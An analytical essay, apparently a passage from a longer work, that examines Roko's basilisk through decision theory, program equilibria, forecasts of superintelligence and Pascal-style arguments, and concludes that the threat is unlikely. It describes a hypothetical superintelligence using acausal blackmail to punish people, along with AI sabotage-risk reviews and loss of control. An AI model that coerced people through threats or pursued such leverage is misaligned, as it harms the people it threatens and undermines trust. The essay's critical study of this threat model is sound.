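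A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had similarly agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because that model's abilities were also limited. This reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and by definition it can't apply to a superintelligence. It may already be running out for research and development by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

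## Could people model a superintelligence well enough to be blackmailed by it?

A superintelligence that nobody could predict would be dangerous, but it would have difficulty blackmailing anyone who lived before it. Blackmail normally starts with a message. In *The Blackmail Equation*, an account of a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop, a mysterious stranger tells the Countess of Rectitude that he will reveal her affair with Baron Chastity unless she gives him money. His strategy can be simple as long as she believes the threat.

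Roko's AI could not send a message to people in 2010. Its threat would have to be acausal blackmail, which involves no message or other causal influence and works only if the victim predicts the blackmailer's policy. If people can't make that prediction, the threat can't influence them. Whether an AI could have any reason to carry out such a threat depends on an unsettled dispute about rational choice.

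### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) give each player a payoff of 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the players are two copies of the same deterministic program, and both know it.

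Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences. Neither copy's choice can cause the other's, so a CDT agent treats the other copy's choice as fixed. If the other copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p on average and defecting yields 2p + 1. Defecting is better whatever p is, so both copies defect and get 1 each. Many decision theorists accept this result.

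Other people think it is a mistake, because the copies cannot choose differently. The only possible results are 2 each or 1 each, so the program should cooperate. This reasoning underlies the logical decision theories. Under these theories, an agent also considers how its choice is correlated with the choices of agents that model it or reason as it does. Yudkowsky proposed the first of them, timeless decision theory (TDT), on LessWrong. The cryptographer Wei Dai followed in 2009 with updateless decision theory (UDT), in the post *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

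The players don't have to be perfect copies. If the other player makes the same choice 90% of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the two choices match more than 75% of the time.

The best-known problem of this kind has only one player. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has filled the opaque box only if she expected the player to take that box alone. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in them. It averages $11,000, while an agent that takes only the opaque box averages $990,000.

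Not every correlation matters in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people both love smoking and develop cancer. Smokers get cancer more often, but giving up smoking would not help anyone, because the lesion, unlike Newcomb's predictor, doesn't respond to what people would decide. Their theory, functional decision theory (FDT), is closely related to TDT and UDT. It recommends smoking in the lesion case and taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

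### Why a CDT agent would not punish anyone

Once an AI exists, punishing people for not having helped create it uses resources and cannot make it exist any sooner. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what its act can still cause, so it would not punish them. It might punish someone to deter others from doing something later, but it has nobody left to deter from failing to create it.

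The same reasoning applies to ordinary threats. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a woman warns a man that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals a small amount anyway. Under CDT she should not retaliate, because revenge would only add to her losses. Standard game theory therefore discards any equilibrium that depends on a threat the person making it would not want to carry out when the time came.

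The answer is different under UDT. A UDT agent chooses a policy, meaning a plan for how to respond to each thing it might observe, and it judges policies by what it believed before observing anything. If thieves avoid people who always take revenge, the woman would rarely have to take revenge, and the policy could be worth having. So under UDT it can be right to carry out a threat after it has failed, which makes Roko's idea at least conceivable.

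A CDT agent could also rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if such an agent expects someone to copy it and then make it play against the copy, CDT recommends changing its code beforehand so that both will cooperate. But the agent has a reason to do this only if the change comes before the copying and so affects the copy. Roko's AI would need to influence predictions that people made before it existed. Rewriting itself could not change those predictions, so a CDT agent would not turn itself into the basilisk.

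Nobody knows which decision theory a superintelligence would follow, if any, so this does not settle the matter.

### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's page on the basilisk explains Roko's reasoning with two agents who live at different times, Alice and a later program called Bob. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice knows Bob's exact source code and is certain that he will exist one day, so his threat can influence her before anyone has built him.

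If Bob follows CDT, the threat fails because Alice can see from his code that he will not waste resources punishing her for a decision she has already made. If he follows TDT or UDT, he can reason that Alice has, in effect, a copy of his code in her head, so she will have predicted whatever he decides. He may therefore decide to punish so that she will have predicted it.

This kind of blackmail requires each side to predict the other. Alice has to work out what Bob will do, because otherwise his policy cannot affect her choice. Bob also has to know that her choice depended on his policy, or he has no reason to stick to it. In the discussion under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, one participant says that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma similarly requires each player's decision to depend on the other's. The dependence can come from a common cause, as when two siblings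 reason alike because they have similar genes.

Newcomb's problem is easier than Roko's basilisk because only the predictor has to model anyone. The player needs to know her track record and her rule for filling the box, and both are given in the problem. Nobody has stated a superintelligence's rule for punishing people.

*Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution* suggests that people have generally predicted the animals, plants and tools around them better than these could predict people, and that AI may be the first exception. If so, a superintelligence may be able to predict people well enough to meet the second of Bob's two requirements, at least for people who left enough records. The first would still be unmet, because it depends on how well people can predict the AI.

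### What an AI would gain by punishing

Yudkowsky's main objections to the basilisk concern this missing half. In his theory, even players who both want to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma can do so only if they know a great deal about each other. He wrote in 2014 that he thought nobody on Earth had that kind of knowledge about a future AI. He also asks why anyone would try to acquire it, since doing so would only give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threat.

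His other objection is that an AI gains more from being believed than from punishing. If people expect punishment and help, the AI has what it wanted. Actually punishing those who didn't help is an extra expense, so the ideal result for the AI is that everyone believes the threat and it then does nothing. In the terms of the prisoner's dilemma, it would like the other player to cooperate while it defects. (Yudkowsky mentioned further obstacles without describing them, so nobody else can assess those.)

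A participant in the discussion under *A few misconceptions* objected that an AI reasoning this way would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although Roko's argument assumes it takes one. The reply was that an agent would like to fool Newcomb's predictor too, but the problem is set up so that it can't. People who lived before the AI are not reliable predictors, so nothing comparable forces the AI to be honest with them.

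Some simple algebra shows how these objections fit together. The model that follows is only an illustration, and it should not be attributed to Yudkowsky or any other writer. It has six quantities:

- g is what the AI gains if a particular person helps to create it.
- c is the expected cost to the AI of having a policy of punishing that person for not helping.
- a is the chance that the person expects punishment if the AI really is a punisher.
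- b is the chance that the person expects punishment if it is not.
- d is the chance that the person helps if they expect punishment.
- e is the chance that they help if they don't.

If the AI is a punisher, the person helps with probability ad + (1 − a)e. If it isn't, the probability is bd + (1 − b)e. The difference is (a − b)(d − e), so punishing pays only if

g(a − b)(d − e) > c.

The factor a − b measures how well the person can tell a punisher from a non-punisher, and d − e measures how much expecting punishment changes what they do.

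| Situation | a | b | d − e | When punishing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight insight, some compliance | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.1 | If g is more than 1,000 times c |
| Perfect insight, some compliance | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | If g is more than 10 times c |
| Great fear, no insight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Never |
| Perfect insight, refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Slight insight, threats put people off | 0.51 | 0.50 | −0.1 | Never |

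The third row describes someone who is terrified of the basilisk but cannot know what a real superintelligence would do. The AI benefits from this person's fear whether or not it punishes anyone, so it has no reason to punish. The frightened respondents in the 2016 survey seem to have been in this position, so their anxiety, though real, gave no AI a motive to hurt them.

The last row matches the objection of the commenter who told Roko that threats of torture would bring out a mob with pitchforks. If people respond to a threatening design by trying to stop it, the threat makes the AI less likely to exist.

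Nobody can reliably estimate g and c. One person's help would usually make very little difference to when an AI arrives, but a machine with vast resources might also need very little of them to punish someone. The case against the basilisk should therefore rest on whether a is greater than b at all, and whether d is greater than e, rather than on 1,000 being a large number.

The inequality applies only to an AI that follows something like UDT. A CDT agent would treat the left-hand side as zero, because nothing it does can change whether the person helped.

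### Would a rough model be enough?

Under Vinge's principle, people can't foresee every move of a stronger player, but they may still foresee its general policy. Deep Blue's team, for example, knew that the program ranked a draw above a loss. RationalWiki's comparison with an ant modelling a human therefore doesn't establish that a must equal b.

Defenders of the basilisk reply that people can know whether an AI will punish them without understanding its physics or engineering, because most of its mind has no bearing on that decision. They argue that the relevant reasoning is short enough for a human to follow: an AI wants to exist, people might help if they expect punishment, and so it should be the kind of AI that punishes.

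But people can follow an argument without knowing whether a machine will act on it. Deep Blue's team knew how it ranked draws and losses because they had built it. A superintelligence could follow the same short argument as people and then reject it because of something they have missed, and they couldn't tell without seeing the rest of its reasoning. People already know one reason it might reject the argument, which is that it would prefer to let them believe the threat without using resources to carry it out.

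The short argument also leads to the same conclusion whichever AI people eventually build. Someone who finds it convincing will expect punishment equally whether or not the AI would punish them, so a equals b however strongly they believe the argument.

A defender could say the argument is so compelling that every superintelligence would have to act on it, so anyone who understands it predicts the AI correctly. This reasoning is circular, since an AI has a reason to punish only if people give in because they foresee it, and people have a reason to give in only if the AI will punish. It is equally consistent for people to ignore the idea and for no AI to punish anyone, and the short argument gives no reason to think this outcome is less likely.

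People may learn much more about particular AI systems as they get closer to building a superintelligence. Its developers might eventually be able to examine it and find that it would punish those who hadn't helped. But the people most likely to have the knowledge that the threat requires are also best able to remove the threat. They could change the design or not finish it, as Yudkowsky said he would do.

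### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied agents that know each other's source code. In a program game, each player submits a program to choose their move, and each program can read the other's code first. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the researcher Caspar Oesterheld explains the idea with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can either take $1 or give the other player $3. If both give, each gets $3, but either would be $1 better off by taking instead. Now suppose both submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Both programs cooperate, so each player gets $3. If one player submitted a different program, the other's program would defect and the first player would get at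 most $1, so neither has a reason to switch.

According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), four separate works described this program between 1984 and 2004. The program is fragile, because an extra space in one copy makes both programs defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two such programs will also defect if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

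Proofs give a sturdier kind of cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) constructs agents that can cooperate without having identical code and that never cooperate with an opponent who defects. The simplest idea is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs might seem to be stuck, each waiting for the other, but Löb's theorem gets them out:

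1. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate, and let T be the theory in which they look for proofs.
2. If T proves C, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and C will be true.
3. T can establish this about the two programs, so T proves □C → C.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves C. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

So Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from trusting its successor in general, also lets two programs trust each other in a particular case. The agents in the 2014 paper were not computable, because they could search through infinitely many proofs. The 2016 paper gets a similar result for programs with limited resources, using a new version of the theorem.

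Programs can also simulate one another, but if two programs each simulate the other, the process never ends. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer discuss a solution in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). With a small probability, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and responds to what the opponent does. If that probability is 1%, the chain stops after about 100 programs on average. This no longer works with three players, because each program would have to simulate two others. Each simulation would then start nearly two new ones on average, and their number would keep growing.

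These results weaken the ant objection. An agent can predict another without simulating everything it does, and a simple program can prove something about a much more complicated one if the complicated one's structure makes the proof possible. In principle, Alice could know that Bob would punish her without knowing every detail of his thinking, just as engineers can know that a cat recogniser will never give a probability above 1.

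But these programs can all read each other's code, and people in 2010 could not read the code of a machine that nobody had written. No one can read a person's code either. Oesterheld says of another human being that "there's no source code, I can't really 'run' you". People sometimes cooperate because they think they reason alike, but he finds it hard to say how similar even two brothers are. A person and a superintelligence would presumably be much less similar.

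Rough checks of a program's code are a poor substitute for understanding it. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words but defected anyway. A person who expects punishment because an AI's likely reasoning resembles Roko's is relying on a similarly rough check.

Each player in these games also wants the other to understand them, since that is how both get $3. Alice has no such reason to understand Bob, because she is better off if his threat cannot reach her.

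### Refusing as a policy

Someone who understood a blackmailer well enough for a threat to work could still refuse to give in. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer who has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000 within a day. Because she doesn't want to harm herself, she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

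A CDT agent pays, because once the demand has arrived, losing $1,000 is much better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she starts the program. An FDT agent would refuse, and the blackmailer can foresee this too, so she doesn't start it. A UDT agent would also refuse, because it compares whole policies, and a policy of refusing prevents the demands that a policy of paying would invite.

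The advice depends on how good the blackmailer's predictions are. If she wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. Above an error rate of 0.1%, paying is cheaper, and an FDT agent pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the agent should pay, which seems to be a slip for 0.11%.)

Many philosophers find the advice to refuse strange. Once the letter has arrived, refusing can't prevent it, and paying would save the recipient $999,000. Schwarz, a philosopher who criticises FDT, traces advice of this kind to the idea that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent who has it. On a causal view, refusing may be irrational even if it is good to be a person who refuses. Both sides agree that it would help to commit to refusing before the blackmailer makes her prediction, and even a CDT agent would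 pay for the chance to do so.

Roko's AI would judge people only after it existed, so anyone alive before then has time to become a refuser. In the inequality, a refuser is someone for whom d equals e. The AI gains nothing from a policy of punishing this person, however well they understand the AI. Greater intelligence also helps the refuser, because a more capable AI is less likely to mistake them for someone who would have given in.

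A person can refuse the blackmail without a perfect commitment or a view about decision theory. This answers the objection that human beings can't reliably commit themselves to anything, since they give in to some threats and resist others. Someone who hears about the basilisk, finds it silly and carries on as before already has d equal to e. Someone who is slightly more likely to help out of fear has a small d − e, which matters only if they can also tell a punisher from a non-punisher.

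A harder objection is that Bob can adopt a stubborn policy too. If Alice commits to ignoring threats, Bob might commit to punishing her anyway, hoping she will foresee this and give in. A commenter on *A few misconceptions* argued that this removes Alice's advantage in acting first, because she can predict what Bob will do before he exists. UDT can recommend carrying out threats as well as resisting them, as the example of the thief shows, so it is not obvious which of two UDT agents should back down.

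In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky described what he considered an obvious equilibrium, in which people "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". He said a formal proof would need a better worked-out version of timeless decision theory. Nobody has yet defined such an equilibrium formally. This is difficult partly because a definition has to distinguish threats from offers. A shop that keeps its goods unless customers pay is not blackmailing them, but explaining why requires some account of what each side would have done otherwise.

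The theories are also unfinished. Soares and Fallenstein say there is no fully satisfactory account of what would happen if an algorithm gave a different output from its actual one. Wei Dai, who invented UDT, is now unsure whether it is on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he lists several unsolved problems. One concerns a population of mostly TDT or UDT agents, with a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify. If they meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma, the CDT agents do best, because the others cooperate with them.

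Another problem Dai raises bears directly on the basilisk. UDT assumes that an agent has access to its own source code and can use it to work out mathematically how its decisions correlate with those of other agents. Humans don't have this access, and Dai asks how they are supposed to reason about these correlations. Alice therefore needs both Bob's source code and her own, and no person has either.

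Someone who fears the basilisk because of UDT is therefore relying on a theory that its inventor doesn't know how to apply to people. Acausal blackmail may still be possible between advanced AI systems that can inspect each other.

### Payoffs for discoveries nobody has made

Alan Forrester rejects the whole approach in *Roko's basilisk*, a post on his blog about critical rationalism. This is Karl Popper's philosophy, which holds that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism. In decision theory, an agent attaches a payoff to each possible consequence of its actions. Forrester argues that new knowledge creates possibilities that nobody can know about in advance, so nobody can attach payoffs to them, and no version of decision theory can handle decisions that depend on them.

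This objection is too strong as a general rule. People who fund medical research don't know what the researchers will discover, but they can still judge that a cure would be worth more than a failure. They attach rough payoffs to broad kinds of result. The objection has more force against the basilisk, which depends on specific details of a machine that doesn't exist. To estimate g and c, someone would have to know what the AI wanted, what else it could do with its resources and how other agents would react if it punished people, all of which depend on discoveries that nobody has made.

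Forrester also argues that threats undermine the growth of knowledge, because people who are afraid spend their time appeasing or resisting whoever threatens them. Building an AI takes much new knowledge, so the basilisk's threats would reduce its own chances of existing. In the inequality, this would make d smaller than e. Fear plausibly has this effect on most people, but there are exceptions, such as the Soviet engineers who designed successful aircraft while in prison.

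His remaining argument is that all knowledge comes from varying ideas and selecting among them, so no intelligence could work in a way people couldn't understand. If he is right, a superintelligence of the kind Roko imagined is impossible. But the ant objection also fails, because people could in principle understand any machine that threatened them, though they would still have to know which machine that would be.

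## What do forecasts of superintelligence imply about the basilisk?

Forecasters disagree much more about when AI will surpass people than about whether it can. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. In spring 2026 it asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To count, an AI system on the market must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

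In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave the milestone an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2047. Without that assumption, these answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The milestone is also well short of superintelligence, because a system could reach it and still be worse than the best person in every field.

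In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and US adults a narrower question, whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expect it will. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, also thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work. The staff know the technology well, but they also chose to work for a company that is betting on it. And a great discovery doesn't require superintelligence, since AI systems that prove famous theorems still fail at most freelance projects.

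The AI Futures Project, known for its AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when an AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is much closer to superintelligence. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the chance of such an AI before 2028 at 35–65%. It also predicted that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed things down. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given under a 4% chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November.

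In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year.

### How much to trust the dates

In a large 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2060. A year later it had moved up to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which adds that the answers depend heavily on how the question is framed and that nobody has a track record of predicting this kind of event.

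Forecasters do have a record on smaller questions, and most of them expected AI progress to be slower than it was. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts had done better, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. For example, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was resolved in 2026. A single outcome given a 20% chance is weak evidence, but together with Todd's comparison it suggests that the panel's dates may be too late.

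None of these forecasts gives any visible weight to the production claim. The experts whom Murphy and colleagues quote in favour of slow progress cite economic bottlenecks and unexpected barriers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) turned the main objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts into nine statements, which 111 experts then rated. None of the statements is that a creation can't surpass its creator. The nearest is about whether existing methods can produce an AI better at science than the best human scientists, and only 27% agreed that they can. But someone can doubt today's methods without doubting all possible methods. The surveys had no direct question about the production claim, so a few respondents may believe it, but the median expert, at 80%, can give it only a low probability.

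### Capability is not motive

All these questions are about what AI will be able to do. The forecasts would be equally correct whether an AI that outperformed every professional wanted to cure diseases, win at chess or please its owner. Mowshowitz lists six things that people mean by AI "timelines", including the arrival of some capability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death. A date for any of these is not evidence of whether an AI would punish people for not having helped create it.

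Experts disagree on whether future AI will have goals. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, while 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced ones.

Some surveys ask about bad outcomes, but separately from dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, half the participants expected it by 2030. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. A forecast of extinction is not a forecast of the basilisk, because fear of an AI that would kill everyone, including those who had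 helped it, gives nobody a reason to help.

### Multiplying the steps

The probability that a particular person suffers the basilisk's punishment is a product of conditional probabilities. Let S mean that people build a superintelligence, T that it reasons in a way that can favour carrying out threats about the past, G that it judges a policy of punishing this person to be worth the cost, N that nothing prevents it from acting on that judgement, and R that it can reach the person or make an accurate copy. Then

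P(punishment) = P(S) × P(T | S) × P(G | S, T) × P(N | S, T, G) × P(R | S, T, G, N).

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the arithmetic works, and no survey supports them.

| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Invented probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| S: a superintelligence exists | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| T: it can favour threats about the past | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| G: it judges punishment worth the cost | 0.01 | 0.0016 |
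| N: nothing prevents it | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| R: it can reach or copy the person | 0.5 | 0.0002 |

The result is 1 in 5,000. Even if superintelligence were certain, the result would rise only to 1 in 4,000. Most of the reduction comes from G, which is low because an AI gains from punishing people only if they could tell in advance that it would.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Someone who divides an ordinary journey to work into twenty steps and cautiously gives each a 70% chance will end up below 0.1%. The steps of a real journey are each much more likely than that, and they tend to go right or wrong together. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps to reach 0.4%, and a reader objected that some of the steps, such as cheaper computing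 and a huge increase in chip production, were strongly correlated. The authors agreed but said they had allowed for this. Their 46% for chip production assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and it would otherwise have been much lower.

The table has a fault of this kind. An AI that judges punishment worthwhile has presumably already considered its other goals, so part of the doubt in N may repeat the doubt in G. If N is certain once G is true, the result rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,250. The chain also leaves out other routes to the same harm, such as an AI that punishes people because a vengeful owner told it to. A complete estimate would add the probabilities of these routes.

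People are also bad at putting numbers on remote possibilities. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), describes an earlier survey by the same institute that asked about human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were shown some other probabilities as examples, the median was 750,000 times lower, or about 1 in 15 million. A figure of 1 in 5,000 for the basilisk could easily be too high by the same factor, or too low by a factor of up to 5,000, since a probability can't exceed 1.

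### Pascal's wager and its rivals

A frightened reader may answer that a small probability isn't enough to dismiss the threat. In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is worth betting on God's existence, because the possible gain is infinite and the stake is finite. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* examines the basilisk's debt to older religious arguments. In the basilisk's case, let p be the probability of punishment for not helping, H the harm it would do, and k the cost of helping. If helping gives complete protection, it is worthwhile when

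pH > k.

With p at 1 in 5,000, the punishment has to be more than 5,000 times as bad as the burden of helping for the argument to work. A thousand years of torture would easily be bad enough. If H has no limit, any probability above zero is enough, so adding steps to the chain will never refute the argument.

The usual reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish exactly the people who bet on the others. There are many possible AIs too. Let q be the probability that an AI will punish this person equally severely for helping. Helping is now worthwhile only if

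(p − q)H > k.

However large the harm H is, it is a reason to help only if p is greater than q, and a reason to refuse if q is greater.

Roko's AI has a reason to punish people, but it is easy to give its opposite a reason of the same kind. Defenders therefore can't show that p must be greater by calling the opposite AI an arbitrary invention. Suppose a careful project and a reckless one are competing to build the first superintelligence. An AI that would exist only if the careful project won could want people in the past to refuse to help the reckless one, and by Roko's reasoning it might punish those who helped. Two rival AIs could each threaten anyone who helped the other. Or an AI might reward people who ignored every such threat, because it does better in a world where threats don't work. A person who accepts Roko's reasoning has to take all these possibilities seriously, and can't use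 that reasoning to decide which project to support.

This doesn't prove that p and q are equal. If H is a trillion times k, a difference between p and q of slightly more than one in a trillion is enough to decide the matter, and nobody could show that the difference is smaller than that. If the harms on both sides are infinite, the calculation has no answer. The objection does show that Pascal's argument depends on what goals real AIs are likely to have. Multiplying by a huge H only helps someone who already knows whether p or q is larger, and nobody currently does.

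People who let tiny probabilities of vast harm decide what they do are also easy to exploit in practice, because anyone can invent a threat and make the punishment worse if the victim finds it too unlikely to act on. A person who always gave in would have to obey whoever threatened the worst punishment. Some decision theorists avoid this by limiting how much any outcome can count, and others by ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Both rules have awkward consequences in other cases, so neither is generally accepted.

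### Could it punish the dead?

The basilisk argument requires that people can create something more capable than themselves. Depending on when superintelligence arrives, the argument may also require that a superintelligence can reconstruct people who have died. If Lifland and colleagues are right, nearly everyone who has heard of the basilisk will still be alive when a superintelligence arrives, so it will not need to copy them to punish them. If it arrives in 2150, it can punish today's readers only by reconstructing them.

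An AI could need very little evidence to convict someone, since a single old post might prove that its author knew about the basilisk and did nothing. Rebuilding that person would take far more information. Suppose someone leaves behind a million words of messages. At roughly one bit per letter of English, that is about five million bits, or half of one per cent of the 10⁹ bits that Mahoney thought a brain could learn. The comparison is rough, because much of what a person knows is common knowledge that an AI could find elsewhere. Photographs, recordings and DNA would add a great deal, but most private thoughts and forgotten experiences leave no readable trace.

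A more intelligent AI could make better use of the evidence about a person's life, but it could not tell which of two lives happened if both would have left exactly the same traces. It also could not create every possible version of the person. If only 300 independent yes-or-no facts were missing, there would be about 10⁹⁰ versions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The AI would therefore have to settle for a plausible imitation.

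Philosophers disagree about whether hurting even a perfect copy of a dead person would hurt the original. Suppose the AI makes two copies and tortures only one. Both have the same memories and the same claim to be the dead person, but they are two people, so they can't both be identical to one. Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that identity is not what matters, and that someone who will have one's memories and character may deserve the same concern as one's own future self. Others think that a person is a living organism, whose life ends at death even if someone later builds a copy.

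Someone who accepts the second view could still care about the copy as they would about a stranger, if it can suffer. Field found that 57% of the experts agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about. A digital copy of a human seems a good candidate.

The AI's incentive to punish a copy depends on what people believed before the AI existed, not on whether a copy is really the same person. Someone who was sure that their copy would be somebody else, and didn't care about it, would not have helped out of fear, so the AI would gain nothing from a policy of punishing that copy. A defender might reply that the reader could already be a copy whom the AI is testing. But the test would require the same lost information about the original person, because a copy with an invented past would reveal nothing about what the original would have done.

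### What the makers would want

If the people who build a superintelligence control what it does to those who didn't help, they have no good reason to make it punish anyone, since the punishment would come too late to help create it. If they don't control this, its goals could be almost anything, and there is little reason to expect this punishment rather than its opposite or indifference.

Both halves of the dilemma have exceptions. Makers who control their AI might be cruel, or might announce while building it that it will punish everyone who doesn't help. But such an announcement would be ordinary blackmail by humans, and other people could respond by stopping the project or calling the police. An uncontrolled AI might happen to punish people who hadn't helped it, but without evidence about its goals, people can't tell whether helping would make them safer.

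In Roko's story, the makers succeed in giving the AI human goals but fail to notice that it will use punishment to pursue them. To expect this, one has to think they will control the AI well enough to make it benevolent but not well enough to remove a flaw that people have been discussing since 2010. That could happen, since companies often release software with known faults. But anyone who found this flaw in a real design would do better to report it than to help finish the AI.

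Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align even a superhuman AI researcher with human aims. If they are right, the companies may well lose control of their AI, which is a much more likely danger than the basilisk. Loss of control would threaten people whether or not they had helped build the AI. To address this danger, Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown in developing the most advanced AI.
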